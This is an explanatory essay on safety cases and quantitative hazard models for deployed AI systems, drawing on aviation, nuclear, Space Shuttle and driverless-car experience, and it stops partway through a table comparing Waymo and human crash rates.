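# Safety cases for deployed AI systems when hazard models are uncertain

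## What are a safety case, a hazard model and a risk target?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases to show a regulator that they understand what could go wrong and have dealt with it, and some AI developers have begun to write them too. Engineers often describe how accidents could happen (a hazard model), use this model to estimate how much harm to expect, and compare the estimate with a limit (a risk target). Estimates for aircraft parts are based on long records of past failures, but AI systems have little such data, and estimates for them can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

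Safety cases originated in Britain. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to 1965, when the UK nuclear industry adopted them in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators were moving from prescribing rules to setting goals, leaving the operator, who knows the plant, to choose how to meet them and justify the choice. This approach suits a technology that changes faster than the rules do. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and, most recently, high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how easily a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Critics also point out that nobody has robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation. Habli and colleagues favour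 the approach but concede that industries adopt it largely because it looks sensible.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "this assistant will cause fewer than 0.3 expected deaths a year". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, such as test results, operating records, analyses and expert judgement. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually through several smaller claims.

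The reasoning in a safety case needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate what an assessor has measured from what the assessor would like to conclude. If testers tried to misuse an AI assistant and 2% of their attempts succeeded, the assessor would like to conclude that 2% of real attempts will succeed. That conclusion requires some reason to think that the testers resemble real attackers. Bloomfield and Rushby also advise recording doubts in the safety case, then either refuting each one or openly accepting it as a remaining risk.

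A finished case should state both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment. These two judgements are easy to confuse. For example, assessors might judge that the probability of a critical failure is below one in a billion per hour and be 95% confident of that, which amounts to expecting to be wrong one time in twenty. With AI systems, the problem is too little confidence. Nobody understands in detail how a learned system works, so assessors use methods that treat it as a black box, such as random testing and red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker). Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give very low confidence.

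Harm is death, injury or other damage. A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

Hazards depend on the setting as much as on the system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the same software can be harmless in one aircraft and deadly in another. Similarly, before anyone can argue that an AI system is safe, the claim has to specify who will use the system, for what, and with which other people and machines around it.

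### How to build a hazard model

A hazard model describes, with numbers, how hazards arise and lead to harm. Analysts can build one by starting from the causes of the hazards or from the harm.

To draw a fault tree, the analyst starts from the accident, called the "top event", and works back to its direct causes, then to the causes of those. The analyst stops at faults simple enough that their probabilities are known or can at least be guessed. Logic gates join the levels. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen; under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the lower events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, adding the probabilities is approximately right if the events are rare.

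*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a small example of how much a calculated risk depends on the form of the hazard model. Two amplifiers run in parallel, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the system fails only when both amplifiers fail, and they fail independently, the probability is one in a million. But a short circuit in either amplifier brings down the whole system, and short circuits make up 5% of failures. A further 5% are miscellaneous failures, which a cautious analyst treats as equally serious. Including both kinds raises the probability to 2 in 10,000. An analyst who assumes that any failure is fatal gets 2 in 1,000. The highest answer is 2,000 times the lowest, although all of them use the same amplifier failure rate. A structural error is a fault in the form of a hazard model, such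 as leaving out the short circuits. A parameter error is a wrong value for a quantity that the model does contain, such as the amplifier's failure rate.

An analyst draws an event tree by starting from a trigger and working forward. For example, a pipe bursts, the alarm sounds or fails, and the operator closes the valve in time or too late. Each branch has a probability, and each path ends in an outcome. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome once the trigger has occurred.

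Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, carry these methods over to AI. They compute risk as a product:

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency of the trigger} \times \text{probability that the sequence completes} \times \text{harm if it does}$$

One hazard model for deliberate misuse uses four factors: the number of people or groups who attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that the necessary steps succeed, and the damage from each success. Because few records of harm can be tied directly to AI, experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of random values from those ranges to show how much the total damage could vary.

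A hazard model covers only the hazards its author thought of. Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree includes only faults that lead to its top event and that the analyst found credible. In their example, a system's known faults each have a probability of about 1 in 1,000. The designers duplicate the parts, and the calculated probability drops to one in a million. But the analysis left out events with a probability of 1 in 10,000. These now dominate the risk, and the system is a hundred times less safe than its designers believe. When a calculation yields something like 10<sup>-16</sup>, Vesely and colleagues advise expecting the system to fail in a way the analyst did not consider.

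Bloomfield and Rushby trace the failures behind modern aircraft accidents to the step at which engineers should establish that the safety requirements cover all the hazards. They attribute no accident to the later step of checking the finished system against those requirements. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the engineers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

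### Kinds of risk target

A risk target is a stated number that the estimated risk must not exceed. Some targets are absolute rates, and the best known comes from US aviation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers, limits the probability of a failure condition according to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect on people | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
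|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates that British officials made for Concorde. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's own systems, so they asked that accidents caused by those systems stay below one per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check this proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of the allowance, or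 one per billion flight hours.

The limit thus applies to each failure condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Murray and colleagues convert it into one catastrophic event every 114,155 aircraft-years. That is right for a single condition, but an aircraft with all hundred conditions at the limit could suffer one about every 1,140 years of flight. The FAA warns that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. Even with aviation's good data, it does not rely on the calculated probability alone. It does not accept a calculation below one in a billion as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and it wants no single failure to lead to catastrophe, whatever probability the applicant calculates.

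Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose an absolute target for advanced AI, which is to keep the probability that the system causes a catastrophe during a stated deployment window below a threshold such as 0.1%. The length of the window matters because a 0.1% chance every month comes to more than 1% a year.

Other targets require the new system to be at least as safe as whatever it replaces. For automated vehicles, this means fewer crashes on average than human drivers cause. The developer doesn't have to defend an absolute figure but does need a benchmark. Many AI systems do work that no machine did before, so their benchmark has to be a person or a combination of people and tools. Merely matching the safety of present practice may also not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that death by autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than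 death in an accident caused by a human driver.

A target can also limit expected harm, which is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. Murray and colleagues mean this kind of target when they refer to expected annual damage above $1 billion. Expected harm puts very different dangers on one scale, but it doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare large ones. An accident that kills five people once in 50 years and one that kills 5,000 people once in 50,000 years both come to 0.1 deaths a year. Anyone who thinks the larger accident is worse needs a separate, stricter limit for it, and Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for more extreme outcomes.

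A hazard model cannot supply the risk target. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, how much risk is tolerable is a social and political matter, which depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

### Two claims at the top

Safety engineers also expect developers to make residual risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Without ALARP, a developer who had met the target could stop there and leave cheap improvements undone.

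The author of a safety case for an AI system can put both demands at the very top. The main claim, that the system is sufficiently safe, then divides into two, and each gets its own argument and evidence:

- The system meets its numerical target, with a stated level of confidence.
- The remaining risk is ALARP.

A driverless warehouse truck, for example, may have to recognise whether a person is waving it through. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that nobody gave. For the numerical claim, the developer sets a maximum rate for this error and tests the finished system on new data that represent the warehouse. Because a test covers only a sample of cases, the system might pass by luck, so the developer might require the chance of wrongly confirming that the system meets the target to be below 1 in 10,000.

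The evidence for ALARP comes from how the developer built the system. It should show whether the engineers kept looking for better settings as long as the search brought real gains, and whether they studied the errors and acted on what they found. Such work seldom has a pass mark, because nobody knows how much training or what type of network counts as safe. The developer therefore records how much each measure gains relative to its cost, and stops when the gains level off. The engineers cannot use the same data to improve the system and to run the final test. Some work supports both claims, especially defining where the truck may operate and monitoring whether it stays there. The old test result may no longer hold under different lighting.

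ALARP and the numerical target each make up for a weakness in the other. ALARP alone could justify a system that nobody can reasonably improve but that is still too dangerous. For example, an image recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best available, but a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way. The numerical target would rule that car out. However, a target alone doesn't become stricter when a better safeguard comes on the market, and it protects nobody if the risk estimate is wrong. Work done to meet ALARP can lower the real risk even if the estimate is wrong. ALARP still requires some estimates, because rejecting a safeguard as too expensive for its benefit means judging that benefit, and knowledge of which measures work best for AI is still immature.

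### The assistant example

Testers can count the warehouse truck's errors, but much of the harm from a general-purpose AI system depends on what users attempt and what happens afterwards. The developer therefore needs a hazard model to estimate deaths from test results. The assistant example illustrates this, and all its figures are invented.

A company offers an AI assistant to the public, and some users try to get its help with acts of violence. The company's hazard model is an event tree with one path to harm. The tree starts with an attempt at misuse, then branches on whether the attempt gets past the safeguards and, if it does, on whether the help the user obtains leads to harm.

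| Input | Invented value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts a year | 100 | 100 attempts a year |
| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 2% | 2 successful attempts a year |
| Share of successful attempts that lead to harm | 1% | 0.02 harmful events a year, or one in 50 years |
| Deaths in each harmful event | 5 | 0.1 expected deaths a year |

The example merges two of Murray and colleagues' four factors, the number of attackers and their attempts, into one figure and splits another, the probability of success, into two steps. The company's risk target, also invented, is a limit of 0.3 expected deaths a year. The estimate is a third of that, and the company claims that its assistant meets the target.

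The four inputs differ in how well the company can check them. Testers can investigate the 2%, at least for the kinds of attack they think of. The 100 attempts include some that the company will never notice. The 1% and the five deaths concern events outside the company's view, and at a rate of one harmful event in 50 years, operating records won't settle them soon. The company has to rely on expert estimates, which can be far off. If the safeguards let through 20% of attempts instead of 2%, and the other inputs are right, the assistant causes one expected death a year, more than three times the target. A tenfold underestimate of any other input would have the same effect, so the company's claim to meet the target is doubtful if any input could be that far off.

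## How accurate are the absolute numbers that hazard models give?

The number that a hazard model gives for an AI system can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and sometimes by much more. Analysts usually put a range around the number, but the range allows only for wrong inputs, not for pathways that the model leaves out. Both problems affect the hazard models that SaferAI, an organisation working on AI risk management, published in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine ways people could use AI in cyberattacks, from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals missile designs, and estimates the yearly damage from each in US dollars.

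### From a scenario to a number

The first of the six steps in the team's method is choosing scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic, rare or nearly identical, and those where AI would make little difference. The remaining scenarios are narrow. One covers groups of about ten criminals who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing application, copy the firm's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

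In the second step, the team splits each scenario into the four factors for deliberate misuse, from the number of attackers to the damage from each successful attack. To estimate the chance of success, the team breaks the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, such as getting into a network and moving from one machine to another. An attack succeeds only if every stage does. Success at one stage can make the next easier, so the experts estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded. The team can then multiply these probabilities without assuming that the stages are independent.

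The third step sets a baseline, which is the damage that attackers would cause without useful help from AI. For the ransomware scenario, the team put together these figures from industry surveys, police reports and its own assumptions:

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group a year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 6.4% | 43% |
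| Damage from each success | $350,000 | $815,000 | $1.9 million |

The low and high chances of success are the products of the low and high values for all nine uncertain stages. The damage figures are the sums of ransom and recovery costs. Multiplying the values in the "most likely" column gives about $100 million a year, compared with $29,000 for the "low" column and $16 billion for the "high" column.

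The number of groups is a single input, but it rests on several assumptions. Ransomware operators share their software with other criminals, called affiliates, for a cut of the ransom. The team starts from an estimated 700 affiliates and assumes that 200 of them are groups of about ten people. It then assumes that 40% of these groups attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups. The team applies the last two percentages to groups, but they describe attacks, and one busy group may account for many attacks.

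Sources also define an attempt differently. One reports 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, which Murray and colleagues calculate is about 160,000 a year for each person involved. That total probably includes every phishing email or every scan for weaknesses. Murray and colleagues count only attempts to break into a machine that the criminals already know is vulnerable. They settle on 200 attempts a year, after estimating 150 from the hours a group can work, 350 from records of past successes and 400 from the number of ransoms a group would need to keep going.

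The team checked the baseline against total ransom payments. If all affiliates earned as much per person as these groups, they would collect about $600 million a year, not far from a reported total of $813 million for 2024. But the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated damage. The rest is the victims' cost of recovery. The match is worse for the number of attacks. The team cites evidence that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a group of ten, but its most likely values imply only 13.

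In the fourth step, the team chooses measurable signs of how much an AI system could help an attacker. It uses two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty. For some of them, it asks what value each factor would have if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

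The link between task and factor is weak in places. For example, the team uses Cybench to estimate whether AI would make victims more likely to pay, though neither benchmark tests persuasion. The team reasons that Cybench's cryptography puzzles are at least relevant to how well the criminals encrypt the files.

### Asking experts

The fifth step is to ask people for the estimates. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller firms, which alone required 50 estimates from each of them (ten factors at five levels of AI ability). For each estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They first worked alone, then discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then estimated again.

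The experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than over probabilities. Their differences over quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. Probabilities may have varied less partly because they cannot exceed 100%. A probability that starts at 70% cannot double, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit. This limit constrains the assistant example less, because its two probabilities, 2% and 1% (both invented), could rise 50-fold and 100-fold before reaching 100%.

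More testing of the AI system's hacking skills would not have settled the experts' disagreement about the number of attackers. Some thought the main barrier to becoming an affiliate was not technical. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, for example. Others expected newcomers to do without an operator and use old, freely available ransomware code.

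The team also examined whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from everyone else's, as one might expect if they knew when to be unsure. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the other guesses averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8. Some experts' ranges are therefore a poor guide to how far their guesses were from their colleagues', and these correlations don't measure how far the whole group was from the truth.

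For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts because people could not have supplied the thousands of estimates required. It had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI system made by Anthropic, play five kinds of security specialist. Human and simulated experts both worked on the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, so the team could compare their estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

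These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. The human experts expected AI to cause a much larger increase in total damage than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed more closely with one another, perhaps only because one AI system simulated all five. Eight of the nine scenarios therefore rely on a method that gave much lower estimates than people did in the one case that allowed a comparison.

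### Combining the estimates

The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In the assistant example, suppose the company is 90% sure that each of its four inputs lies between a third of its best guess and three times that guess (these ranges are invented, like all the figures in the example). In each draw, a computer picks a random value for each input and multiplies the four values to get the expected deaths a year. After many thousands of draws, the company can calculate an average and a range from the results.

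If the errors are independent, all four inputs rarely come out high together or low together. Four errors of a factor of three would multiply to 81 if they all went the same way. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, however, the 90% range for the product is much narrower, because independent errors partly cancel out:

$$3^{\sqrt{4}} = 9$$

Ninety percent of the results lie between about 0.01 and 0.9 deaths a year, within a factor of nine of the company's estimate of 0.1. About one in five exceeds the risk target of 0.3.

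The average result is 0.24 deaths a year, more than twice what the company got by multiplying its best guesses. Uncertainty raises the average because an input that turns out three times higher than expected adds more harm than one that turns out three times lower takes away. The company still narrowly meets a target for expected deaths. If each input could be off by a factor of four instead of three, the average would rise to about 0.4 and the company would miss the target, even with the same best guesses.

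The errors also cancel only if they are independent. If one optimistic analyst supplied all four inputs, they might all be too low, and in the worst case the range would widen to a factor of 81 in each direction. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about everything then produces some very high totals, which would disappear if the computer mixed that expert's estimates with other people's.

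In the ransomware scenario, 100,000 draws based on the simulated experts' estimates give a 90% chance that annual damage with the AI systems available in October 2025 lies between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a difference of about 200 times. The most likely value is $103 million. With an AI system that could solve all the benchmark tasks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the most likely value is $196 million. The two ranges overlap from $30 million to $1.75 billion.

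In nearly all of the nine scenarios, the spread grew as the AI system became more capable. All four factors contributed about equally to it, so better data on one of them would not have made the total precise. For the human experts, the average increase in damage lay above the middle half of the results because a small number of very bad outcomes dominated it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to judge, and that rare disasters probably make up much of the total damage across attacks. They suggest estimating these disasters separately.

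The way experts state their uncertainty can even reverse a finding. In two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large firms and espionage by a leading state, the calculated damage fell when attackers gained the AI systems of 2025. This was partly because the simulated experts expected the tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and narrower ranges lower the average, just as wider ones raised it in the assistant example. Part of the apparent fall therefore comes from the ranges the experts gave, rather than from a change in what attackers can do.

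### Why publish numbers that nobody should use?

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. They describe the figures as illustrative and do not offer them as a forecast, but they think the results can already help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first.

They publish the numbers anyway because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may mean very different things. If one expects ten criminal groups and the other forty, they know what to argue about and what data to look for. In the companion paper on the method, Murray and colleagues add that events can prove a number wrong. If a hazard model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the records show no change, its authors know they have to revise it.

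These are good reasons to build a hazard model, but a safety case that claims to meet a numerical target needs more than a starting point for debate. The companion paper is more hopeful. It acknowledges that high confidence in a safety claim is hard to achieve, but argues that its ranges and Monte Carlo simulation make it possible. The simulation cannot give that confidence by itself. All 100,000 draws use the same four factors and the same stages of attack, so if the hazard model has the wrong form, every draw has the same error.

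### Wrong inputs and wrong forms

The range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion reflects the simulated experts' uncertainty about parameters, such as the number of criminal groups, but does not account for structural errors, such as a missing pathway.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge simplifications in the structure of their hazard models. They assume that each stage of an attack either succeeds or fails, that defenders do not react to the new attacks, and that attackers can use the AI system as if it had no safeguards. The models also exclude completely new kinds of attack because the method starts from known ones.

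Leaving out safeguards and the defenders' reaction makes the damage estimates too high, while leaving out new kinds of attack makes them too low. A developer cannot tell from the hazard models which effect is larger, and so cannot assume that the estimates err on the high side.

The missing safeguards matter most for a developer's safety case because they are the part of the problem that the developer controls. In the assistant example, safeguards are why only 2% of misuse attempts get through. Murray and colleagues could have added a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past safeguards, but left it out because determined attackers could still get past those of leading AI systems. A developer deciding whether to release an AI system also needs to know the total risk, which the nine scenarios do not provide because each is so narrow that covering most cybercrime would take many more.

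More data can correct a parameter error but may not fix a structural one. In the amplifier example from the *Fault Tree Handbook*, better measurements of the failure rate would never have revealed the short circuits missing from the fault tree. Someone has to ask whether the tree is complete, and the person who drew it is not in a good position to do that.

One solution is to have several teams analyse the same system from scratch. In the ASSURANCE project, which the European Union funded, seven teams did this for an ammonia storage plant. The Risø National Laboratory in Denmark coordinated the project with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) summarise it in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*. The plant held ammonia in both refrigerated and pressurised tanks, according to *EU Advances in identifying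 sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, a paper on the project's main results. The accuracy of risk calculations mattered in practice because authorities use them when they license hazardous plants and plan land use, as Abrahamsson (2002) points out in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*.

According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, the teams worked independently, and the organisers wanted to explain the discrepancies between them by comparing their methods and assumptions. All seven teams analysed the same plant, so any difference between their answers had to come from the analysts. A single team cannot detect such differences by running a simulation on its own hazard model, however many draws it makes. Agreement between teams would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because people with the same training may overlook the same hazard.

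SaferAI's nine experts, by contrast, estimated only the values in a hazard model whose form the team had already fixed, so their disagreements are not evidence about whether the form is right. Murray and colleagues see a related problem in their baselines. An expert reviewed each one only after it was finished, and a reviewer who starts from somebody else's numbers may stay too close to them. They suggest having several experts each build a hazard model and then try to agree, although this would cost more.

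### The Space Shuttle

Only actual events can show how far off an estimate was, and there are seldom enough catastrophes to do this. The US Space Shuttle is an exception. Before the loss of Challenger in January 1986, NASA put the probability of losing a shuttle at 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. A study for NASA immediately after the accident put it at 1 in 78 per flight.

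The programme flew 135 missions before it ended in 2011 and lost two shuttles, about one loss per 68 missions. If the risk had been 1 in 10,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in 11,000. The early estimate was almost certainly far too low, probably by a factor of about a hundred. The estimate made after the accident fits the record well, but the analysts who made it already knew that a shuttle had exploded.

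NASA did not have a complete hazard model for the Shuttle at the time of the early 1 in 10,000 figure, so the figure can't be blamed on hazard models in general. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes the safety assessments of the whole vehicle as qualitative, with calculations only for particular subsystems. The figure shows what can happen when an organisation quotes a small number without working through how the system could fail.

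The cause of the accident is a better example of structural error. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of the Shuttle's booster rockets, with a second ring behind the first in case it failed. Hot gas burned through both. The designers had not expected gas to erode the rings, but engineers then found erosion on flight after flight. An analyst who treated the second ring as an independent backup would have multiplied two small probabilities and got a reassuringly low probability of failure, because the calculation left out any cause that could destroy both rings.

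NASA later built a full hazard model of the Shuttle. NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* combined this model with lessons from 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme, starting with the first flight. The aim was to help later programmes understand how much risk a new spacecraft carries before experience has exposed its weaknesses. The recalculated figures are also estimates, but they include failures that nobody had thought of in 1981. A developer releasing a new kind of AI system has to calculate the risk without that knowledge, as NASA did before the first flight.

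### What a possibly unsound argument can support

Structural error puts a limit on how small a risk anyone can credibly claim from a calculation alone. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have made this point about arguments that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. An argument is sound here if its hazard model, inputs and calculation are all good enough for its answer to hold. There are two possibilities, that the argument is sound or that it is not, and the overall probability of an accident has to take both into account:

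$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{accident} \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{accident} \mid \text{unsound})\,P(\text{unsound})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety case usually reports only the first probability on the right, the chance of an accident given that the argument is sound.

Suppose a developer calculates that probability as one in a billion. An assessor thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is unsound, and that in this case the chance of an accident would be one in a thousand. Then

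$$P(\text{accident}) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

The assessor should put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If the developer improved the calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the assessor's figure would hardly change.

A 0.1% chance that the argument is unsound is also optimistic. In Bloomfield and Rushby's aviation example, assessors are 95% confident in the argument, which leaves a 5% chance that it is wrong. If the chance of an accident when the argument is wrong is still one in a thousand, the overall risk is about 1 in 20,000.

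To reduce the risk, the developer has to reduce the second half of the formula. Independent review can lower the chance that the argument is unsound. Safeguards that don't depend on the hazard model being right can make an accident less likely even if the argument is unsound. The same reasoning supports the FAA's rule that no single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever probability the applicant has calculated. If that probability is wrong, it still takes at least two failures to lose the aircraft.

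The same formula works for expected harm. In the assistant example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the hazard model misses an important pathway. Perhaps some users split a dangerous request into several innocent-looking questions, and the company never counts them as attempts. If expected deaths would then be five a year instead of 0.1, the overall figure is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 0.59$$

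deaths a year, almost twice the target (the 10% and the five deaths are invented as well). Better measurements of the original four inputs could remove at most 0.09 of this. To meet the target of 0.3, the company would have to show that the missing pathway is less likely than 10%, or that it would cause no more than about two deaths a year.

Nobody knows how to measure the chance that an argument is unsound. Any figure for it is a judgement, and a critic could reject almost any safety case by choosing a large enough figure. But leaving the figure out is also a judgement, because it treats the chance as zero. Anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion is implicitly claiming that the second half of the formula is smaller than that, and should be ready to say why.

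The formula still allows for very small risks. Suppose an aircraft part has flown for ten million hours without a failure. Even if the calculation of its failure risk is worthless, the part cannot plausibly fail once every thousand hours, because at that rate it would already have failed about ten thousand times. The flight record keeps the second half of the formula small, independently of the hazard model.

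## How much can tests and operating records prove without the hazard model?

A long record of failure-free use puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, even if nobody knows what would cause the failures. The aircraft part's ten million flight hours set such a limit. A lower limit requires a longer record. Testers can show that an AI system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, but have no practical way to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Driverless cars lie in between. The records of the largest fleet show that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but cannot yet show the same for deaths.

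### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and one use has no influence on the next. It then gets through $n$ uses without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants to claim a failure rate below $p$ needs enough uses to make such a run unlikely for any worse system. At 95% confidence, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

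The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 uses to support the same claim. Raising the confidence to 99.99% roughly triples the number of failure-free uses needed, to about 92,000.

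For a system that runs continuously, we count hours instead of uses. Showing that a system meets the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition, one per billion flight hours, would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running day and night, it would take about 340 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that nobody knew how to validate that complex software had a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Requirements this strict had prompted the discussion, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). In 1993 they also looked for other evidence that could support such a claim. Engineers can extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, calculate a system's reliability from its parts, or point to good engineering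 practice. Combining these raises the reliability that an engineer can claim, but not nearly enough to meet such requirements.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions run side by side. Suppose two versions each fail once in about 32,000 hours. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours, and testers could check each version in 11 years. But the calculation depends on independence, and testing that directly requires observing how often both versions fail together, which again takes billions of hours.

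Testing is still useful. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### The record of driverless cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

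By June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. This is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, yet Waymo still considers it too short for a statistical comparison of deaths. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million. The comparison also counts every crash involving one of the cars, whoever caused it.

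The evidence is much better for less severe crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the latest peer-reviewed version of Waymo's own analysis. It covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

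The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provides an outside check. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has been submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. It excludes motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

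The main difficulty was deciding what counts as a crash. US rules then required companies to report any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, whereas human drivers often don't report crashes with injuries. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, and 64 of those 159 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. The table compares those 64 crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance.

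| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
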